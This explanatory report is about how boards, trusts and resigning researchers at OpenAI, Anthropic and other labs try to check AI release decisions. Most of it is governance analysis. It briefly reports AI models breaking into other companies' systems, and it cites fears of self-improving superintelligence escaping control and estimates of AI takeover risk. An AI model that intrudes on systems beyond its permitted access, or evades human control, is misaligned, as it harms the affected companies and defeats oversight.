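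According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about another incident, saying Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume it was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

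Directors can't test a model themselves, so they rely on knowing that someone competent has reviewed it. If an executive wrongly tells them that a review took place or wasn't necessary, the directors lose their only check and may not find out until much later.

Altman disputes the testimony depicting him as dishonest. He told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Some of the witnesses had reasons to be unsympathetic. Murati now runs a rival company, and the former directors were defending the most controversial decision of their careers. Still, they testified under penalty of perjury, and their accounts of the problem are similar.

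### Four days in November

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He, Murati and Toner had begun to document Altman's actions. On 16 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal on a video call the next day.

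The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The board gave the public no examples and was reluctant to explain itself to anyone else. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were calling employees and saying there had been "an evil coup".

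Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Murati signed first, even though she had taken concerns about Altman to the board. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Employees' incentives help explain how OpenAI's board lost so quickly. Suppose an engineer there suspects that the board may be right. She would like to stay if most of her colleagues do, but if 600 of them go to Microsoft, she will be working for a company that can't train its next model. Signing the employees' letter threatening to leave carries little risk for her, because she only has to leave if the board refuses to give in. Every new signature makes it more likely that the others will go, so even people who distrust the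 chief executive have a reason to sign.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and few buyers would have paid that for a company without its staff. Altman gives a more flattering explanation, though the same employee could have had both motives. In November 2026, an interviewer asked him about the 700 employees who the interviewer said had threatened to resign. Altman replied that he had brought together people motivated by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026).

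The board agreed to take Altman back after four days. Toner and McCauley left, and Sutskever lost his seat. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on. Robison (2023) noted that Toner also acquired a bad reputation online. Other directors may remember that if they consider a similar vote.

A board that wanted to delay a model would be asking for much less than this. Few engineers would resign over a six-week delay, and some might welcome it. But if the chief executive refuses to accept the delay, or complies while telling staff that the board is ruining the company, the board's last resort is to dismiss the chief executive. If everyone knows that the staff would reverse the dismissal within a week, the chief executive has much less reason to accept the delay.

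OpenAI's directors could have improved their chances by preparing a written explanation with examples, briefing Microsoft, and making sure the interim chief executive would stand by them. I doubt this would have been enough, given how much money the staff stood to lose, but it would have given undecided employees something to weigh against Altman's version.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review his dismissal. The firm concluded that the old board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, security, the speed of development or the company's finances, according to a statement by the new chair, Bret Taylor, in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and was within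 the old board's discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required it.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive after the board dismissed Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

Toner's account mostly fits with this. She testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But she also said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that it is misleading to treat safety and trust as alternatives, because Altman's alleged deceptions about safety contributed to the loss of trust.

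Marcus is right that the two overlap, because a director who can't rely on reports about safety reviews has a safety concern even if no particular product worries them. WilmerHale's conclusion does rule out a popular account that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model or slow the company down, and none of the directors claims this. Outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence about the Deployment Safety Board because, as Toner and McCauley have pointed out, OpenAI did not release the report to employees, the press or the public.

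According to BGR, the two former directors wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they stood by the dismissal and that several senior leaders had brought the board "grave concerns". Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that they concluded OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not protect the public without regulation. In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that she favours structures that involve more people because the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

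OpenAI's board never tried to order a delay, so the 2023 crisis is weak evidence about what happens when a board does. It is much better evidence of how little a board may know and how hard it can be for directors to discipline a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now addresses this problem through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit's board. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four directors, so he would help review launches he had approved himself. At the time, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

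| Date | Who sat on the committee | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, with five senior OpenAI staff | Recommend safety measures to the full board |
| August 2024 | Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter had joined; Altman remained | The same |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Oversee launches with the full board, including by delaying them |
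| October 2025 | The same four | The same, now backed by agreements with two states |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano announced that he was joining | No announced change |

Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board only in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone is a retired US Army general, and Seligman was previously Sony's top lawyer.

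Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the Safety and Security Committee will, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". It isn't entirely clear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed, because "along with the full board" could mean that either body can stop a release or that both must agree. OpenAI also doesn't specify who decides when the concerns have been addressed.

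In November 2025, Kolter described the power more modestly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). A request is weaker than an order, but he may just have been speaking politely about a power that everyone at the company understands.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the plan, because state attorneys general supervise charities. In exchange, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. The agreements also give Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's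 board, the right to observe all meetings of the for-profit board and see the AI safety information it receives.

Delaware's attorney general described the committee's authority more strongly than Kolter did. Under her terms, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The committee could therefore act on a concern that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover, such as a chatbot harming its users' mental health. Kolter told O'Brien that such problems are within the committee's remit.

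Kolter says the agreements largely confirm powers that the committee already had. But OpenAI could previously have withdrawn those powers by itself, and now two state officials could object to that and go to court. How much this helps depends on whether the officials pay attention, and neither office is likely to hear about a disputed launch in time to stop it.

The committee still gets much of its information from management, the same channel the old directors complained about. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also added regular contact between the committee and the company's safety and security teams, which gives a worried researcher another way to reach the directors. This is probably the most useful change, provided that researchers can speak without an executive in the room.

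Directors also have limited time. In 2024, Kolter was running a university department and held positions at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI launched several models within about ten weeks, each with enough test results to fill a system card. Four or five part-time directors can't examine all of that without help. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. He also thought the commitments could turn out to be just "words on paper".

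### A worried director joins

In September 2026, the committee gained a member with much more experience of AI alignment, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on the subject and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs that show how big he thinks the problem is, not the output of a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

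His two estimates, 4% for the first year and 15% over all three, imply that he expected the danger to grow. For the total to reach 15%, the risk over the second and third years must be about 11.5% if the world gets through the first, or nearly 6% a year. He may have become more worried since. By November, after METR reported on how fast AI research was accelerating, he was warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*.

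Christiano does not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, which he argues would require coordination within and between countries. He says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that developers can help by, among other things, slowing development where necessary. OpenAI almost certainly did not expect him to approve everything. But he has only one vote, and someone who believes that many companies are creating the danger may reasonably doubt that delaying one OpenAI model by a month would reduce it much.

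### Has the committee ever blocked a release?

The public record does not show that the SSC has ever blocked or delayed a model. When O'Brien asked whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Beaumont and CBS News both reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without mentioning the committee. The directors may have pressed for the decision in private or learned of it afterwards.

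A committee can also influence launches without formally stopping any. If executives expect it to object to a model, they may fix the problem or drop the model before asking for approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a record of no blocked releases whether the committee is very effective or does nothing.

Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI, and all AI developers, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the SSC deserves little credit so far. OpenAI could change this without revealing secrets by publishing how many launches the SSC reviewed each year, and how many it delayed or allowed only with extra safeguards.

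### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main check is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the Trust could choose one of the five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, a majority, within four years.

Anthropic picked the first five trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. They own no Anthropic shares, so they would not lose money if a delay lowered the company's value. But nobody outside Anthropic and the Trust has a say in choosing them, so a complacent group of trustees could keep choosing people like themselves.

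The Trust has little direct power over launches. Anthropic requires both the Trust and the board to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, so the trustees could hold up a release in that case. Otherwise, they have to work through the directors. Suppose Anthropic's safety staff wanted to delay a model that its chief executive planned to launch in three weeks. The trustees would have to learn of the dispute and persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors with people who would vote for a delay. This could work over several months but would be very difficult in three weeks.

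Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was due to rise as the Trust gained more seats, but Anthropic did not disclose its size. Anthropic defended the provision as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. After the planned stock listing, the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes. If those votes count the same way on changes to the Trust, no supermajority could form without the founders, but they would also need other shareholders to join them. The trustees are therefore fairly safe from outside investors who dislike a delay, but less so if the founders and large investors both dislike it.

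Anthropic's several thousand employees could also threaten to quit, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, if a board with a majority elected by the Trust dismissed the chief executive. The trust agreement can't make them stay. Anthropic has recruited many people who care about safety, which might help the directors if they could explain their reasons, but OpenAI's directors could also have said in 2023 that many of their staff cared about safety.

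### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has not announced a board committee or outside trust with specific power to delay AI models. Its directors could order a delay through their general authority over the business, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a small majority of the votes through special shares and can replace directors who defy them.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single corporation to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021.

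Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls about three-fifths of its shareholder votes. The board of directors can advise him, but he can remove any director who tries to overrule him. Meta's independent Oversight Board rules on disputes about what people may post on the company's platforms and has no authority over the release of AI models.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as Ortutay and O'Brien note. Musk controls SpaceX. Any safety concern at xAI competes for the directors' attention with rockets and satellites.

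At all three companies, whether a board can stop a release depends largely on whether one or two people agree. Such concentrated control can speed up a delay as well as prevent one. Zuckerberg can hold back a model, as he did with Muse in 2026, without worrying that shareholders will vote him out. At OpenAI's trial, Altman said the founders had started the company partly because they did not think one person should control superhuman AI, "no matter how good their intents are".

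### What the law requires of directors

Fear of a shareholder lawsuit over lost revenue is a poor reason for directors of a Delaware company to reject a delay. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are incorporated there. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board that postponed a model after reading worrying test results would almost certainly meet that standard, even if the delay cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

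Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. They satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone whom a reckless launch might harm can't. The shareholders who sue generally need to own at least 2% of the company between them.

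A stock listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balanced safety against profit. Before a listing, shareholders need 2% of the company's shares to sue, which for Anthropic is $30 billion in shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2%. A small group of wealthy critics could then ask a court whether the directors had weighed safety against profit at all, and impatient investors could sue over a delay. Both groups would probably lose if the directors had read the evidence and recorded their reasons.

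The rule is stricter at OpenAI. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, so they should not weigh the profits from an early launch against the danger. The directors of the nonprofit have no shareholders to consider. Schizer told the jury that they owe the nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that one of their most important jobs is to select and evaluate the chief executive.

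Directors also have a legal duty to try to stay informed. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware judge said that directors could be personally liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. They could also be liable if they had such a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Courts describe this as one of the hardest claims for a shareholder to win.

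Courts have sometimes let shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2015, three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors go ahead, because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream. A lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people.

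A court could easily treat the safety of frontier models as equally central to OpenAI or Anthropic. Their boards therefore need a regular way to hear about dangerous test results, and a director who tells the safety team to stop sending bad news risks personal liability. Since 2023, Delaware courts have also applied a version of this oversight duty to executives, so an executive who hides a serious warning from the board could be liable too.

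The Caremark duty does not require a board to follow the advice it receives. Suppose the safety staff recommend a two-month delay, and the directors discuss it for three hours, then vote to launch because they think the safeguards are good enough. A shareholder would find it very hard to win a Caremark claim, even if the safety staff turned out to be right.

Directors have much less freedom if a launch would break the law. They can't knowingly approve illegal conduct, even if the profit would exceed the fine. California's SB 53 can therefore constrain a board despite its small penalties. If a company's lawyers told the board that a launch would violate the company's published safety framework, and therefore the law, the directors could not approve the launch and accept the fine. A vague framework weakens this protection, since the board can usually find a reading under which the launch complies.

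Such lawsuits also come too late to stop a release. Shareholders usually bring them after an accident, to recover the company's losses, and the directors rarely pay much themselves. Boeing's directors settled their case for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

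## Why have researchers resigned over the pace of development?

Employees who think their company is moving too fast, and can't persuade its executives or directors to slow down, can quit. A number of AI researchers have quit since 2020 and publicly explained why. Their reasons differed, though press coverage tends to treat them as one wave of protest. Some objected to the speed of development or the neglect of safety work, while others left over advertising, a military contract or the freedom to publish. Few, if any, described trying to delay a particular launch.

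### Early departures from OpenAI and Google

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. Several colleagues also left, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had helped build GPT-3, so they did not object to powerful models in themselves. Amodei has since said that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale was not enough without work on safety. He denies the common story that he left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's.

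Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts him among those who left over safety concerns. This is true only in the limited sense that Hinton feared the technology, since he did not accuse Google of ignoring anyone's advice. Hinton wrote at the time that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". He was also 75. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

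### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led this Superalignment team, and OpenAI promised to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ten months later, both leaders resigned within hours of each other (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

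Sutskever and Leike explained their resignations very differently. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months before, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial. He said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, and soon founded the company Safe Superintelligence. He may well have had other reasons that he didn't give. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

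Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Within days, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI's promise was ambiguous enough that both sides could plausibly claim to be right. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and its total tripled every year (a rate invented for illustration). The team's 20 units would be a fifth of the total at first, about 7% after one year and less than 1% after three. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would provide the team's share evenly over the four years or mostly towards the end. The company could therefore have given the team very little in its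 first ten months and still claimed to be on schedule. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would settle the matter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. He was concerned about the company's future conduct more than any existing product.

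Others left OpenAI at about the same time without that complaint. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment research. He wrote that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. His departure left OpenAI with three of its 11 founders, according to Fortune (2024). A count of departing alignment researchers would include both Schulman and Leike, although they said opposite things about OpenAI's support for their work.

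### Leaving to speak more freely

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world, but he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He left mainly because he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. OpenAI disbanded his team but offered to support his work.

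Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that team, left soon afterwards because she believed she could do more from outside. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was also worried about how the company's culture had changed since many important colleagues left, so their departures contributed to hers.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI at around the same time, did cite the pace of development. In January 2025 he wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He argued that even if one company wants to be careful, others can cut corners to catch up. This is close to the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled in 2013. Moving to a more careful company therefore wouldn't have solved Adler's problem, since that company would be in the same race.

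### Three resignations in early 2026

In February 2026, researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the departures together as a warning about risks.

Mrinank Sharma spent two years at Anthropic, where he studied sycophancy and built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that at Anthropic "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not mention the pace of development or accuse Anthropic of a specific failure, and he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He planned to write and hoped to study poetry.

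Sharma may have made more specific complaints inside the company. A footnote to the letter mentions two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Writing in The New York Times, she worried that the company would eventually exploit what people confide to a chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig objected to commercial pressure on the company's business model, not on the timing of its releases.

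The third resignation came in March, when Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, stepped down on "principle" over its agreement with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, describes her concerns about military uses of AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the previous September. The American Bazaar reports that he was frustrated by what he saw as OpenAI's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI. Both had serious objections to OpenAI's conduct, but a slower release schedule would not have addressed them.

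### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He feared that superintelligence, by which he meant AI that far surpasses people, might stop obeying instructions once it could improve itself.

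Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the industry was on course for some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Coxon added that many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for this stage. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays the interview in Greek.

His accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake. His resignation is therefore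 evidence of how one insider saw the incentives, not that Anthropic rejected a recommendation to delay a model. He had been there four months, working on making models more capable, and might not have heard about one.

Coxon had little to gain financially. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to increase its value.

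He said incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US companies on the pace of development more viable, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. He thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Before he posted, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development.

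Neither company immediately responded when Huamani (2026) asked for comment for *Gambling with our lives*. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, in which the marketing site ContentGrip summarizes other coverage.

Researchers Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and Robert O'Callahan also left Google DeepMind in August and September. Axios wrote, without naming anyone, that researchers "particularly from Google" had resigned over safety after years of work.

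### David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

David Robinson was much closer to OpenAI's release decisions than Coxon was to Anthropic's. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Explaining his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

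Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this became riskier as models grew more capable, and wanted layers of protection like those in nuclear power and aviation, which limit the damage when somebody makes a mistake. Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face attack was "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He blamed the culture more than any particular rule. Because he helped write the rules, his view is a serious challenge to the idea that a better framework would be enough.

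OpenAI rejected Robinson's account. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had done so with GPT-6.1 Astra weeks earlier. But its summer pauses came after models had broken into other companies' systems, which fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes things after they have gone wrong.

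Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon but waited until 1 December to publish an open letter. He wrote that he was "no longer convinced" Anthropic's existence made the world better, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. He praised the company's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, but objected to its distrust of rivals.

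Zarkesh argued that Anthropic keeps building more capable models largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared that this gives the company a standing incentive to think badly of its competitors, since a more charitable view would weaken its reason for racing. Coxon had also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If they are right, the race itself creates some of the distrust that speeds it up. Two former employees can't establish that, and Anthropic may have good reasons to distrust OpenAI, as Zarkesh partly accepts. He suggested that Amodei and Altman talk to each other more.

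### What would have kept them?

Different complaints call for different remedies, and a company can't provide all of them by itself. The remedies in the last column are suggestions, and not all of these researchers asked for them.

| Reason for leaving | Who gave it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work lacked resources | Leike | A computing budget with dates and published figures |
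| Values gave way, or might give way, under pressure | Sharma, Kokotajlo | Outside checks on whether the company keeps its promises |
| They did not want to take part in a dangerous race | Adler, Coxon | Limits that also bind rivals |
| The company launches first and repairs later | Robinson | More protection and testing before launch |
| They could speak or work more freely outside | Hinton, Brundage, Campbell | More freedom to publish, though probably not enough |

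A company could fix the first problem within a month if it wanted to, but limits on rivals are much harder because no company can promise them alone. According to The Straits Times, Coxon accepted that Anthropic's efforts were genuine but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He might therefore have resigned even if Anthropic had granted every request its safety staff made.

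### What did the resignations achieve?

The group that left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 had by far the largest effect. They founded Anthropic, whose safety policy influenced its rivals and several laws. Anthropic also became OpenAI's strongest competitor, which presumably made both companies hurry more. Leike and Schulman later left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, so their departures added to a competitor's expertise.

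The effects of the 2024 resignations on OpenAI are less clear. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee 11 days after Leike's public criticism. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not say there was one, and it had also just started training a new model. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after its leaders left.

Coxon's post drew far more attention than any earlier resignation. It had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, according to Lichtenberg. Fortune (2026) later reported over 150 million. These figures count how often the post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read it is lower and unknown.

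Unusually, current Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

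Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but nothing that aligns them robustly. Insofar as there is a plan, he said, it is to make models good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". An employer can't easily dismiss a former employee as bitter or badly informed when the head of its own alignment science work agrees.

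Politicians responded to Coxon's post within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been working on legislation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before the post that the world was unprepared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). ContentGrip reasonably treats the post as one influence among several.

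*AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that chief executives of frontier companies also called for a slowdown within a week, which increased public attention further (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon may have made this easier for them to say, but he can't have given Amodei the idea, since Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July. Anthropic still went on to launch Opus 5.5. On 2 December, Amodei announced steps to slow work on Anthropic's next generation of models, but this was only one day after Zarkesh's letter, too soon for the letter to have been the cause.

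None of these accounts links a resignation to a decision to withhold a particular model. By contrast, researchers still at OpenAI raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved the model.

### Should a worried researcher stay?

A safety researcher who stays at a company can see a model months before the public, run tests on it and warn the people who will decide whether to release it. Marks says he stays because he hopes his work will reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes. If he left, Anthropic would have to replace him, perhaps with someone less worried. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, and then it loses the people most likely to complain.

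How much a researcher achieves by staying depends on what her replacement would do. Suppose a safety researcher would persuade her managers to fix four serious problems over two years, and her replacement would persuade them to fix three. By staying, she gets one more problem fixed, which she has to weigh against what she could do outside the company. Coxon, by contrast, was making models more capable, so his departure slows the race slightly if his replacement is slower. So many people apply for such jobs that one resignation probably has a tiny effect.

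Robinson's experience weakens the argument for staying to have influence. He had about as much influence over the written rules as an employee could hope for, stayed through 12 launches, and still concluded that the culture was failing. Researchers can also keep finding reasons to stay for one more model, particularly if their shares have not vested. The belief that a replacement would be less careful is also convenient, and Anthropic makes the same argument about its rivals.

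Leaving gives people time and freedom to speak, but they soon lose their inside knowledge and can no longer threaten to quit. Employees have the most power when they act together while still employed, as when OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back. Coxon seems to have understood this. He asked whether other researchers should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", rather than simply telling them to follow him out. A group of safety researchers who asked for a minimum testing period, and meant to leave if refused, might achieve more than if they resigned one by one.

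### Why can't a list of departures measure opinion inside a company?

Public resignations provide little of the information needed to judge what staff think. Suppose 40 of a company's 200 safety researchers leave in a year. Three publish warnings, and the other 37 take better-paid jobs, start companies or say nothing. Journalists rarely seek out researchers who stay, so it is hard to know whether most of the remaining 160 agree with the three or hardly any do.

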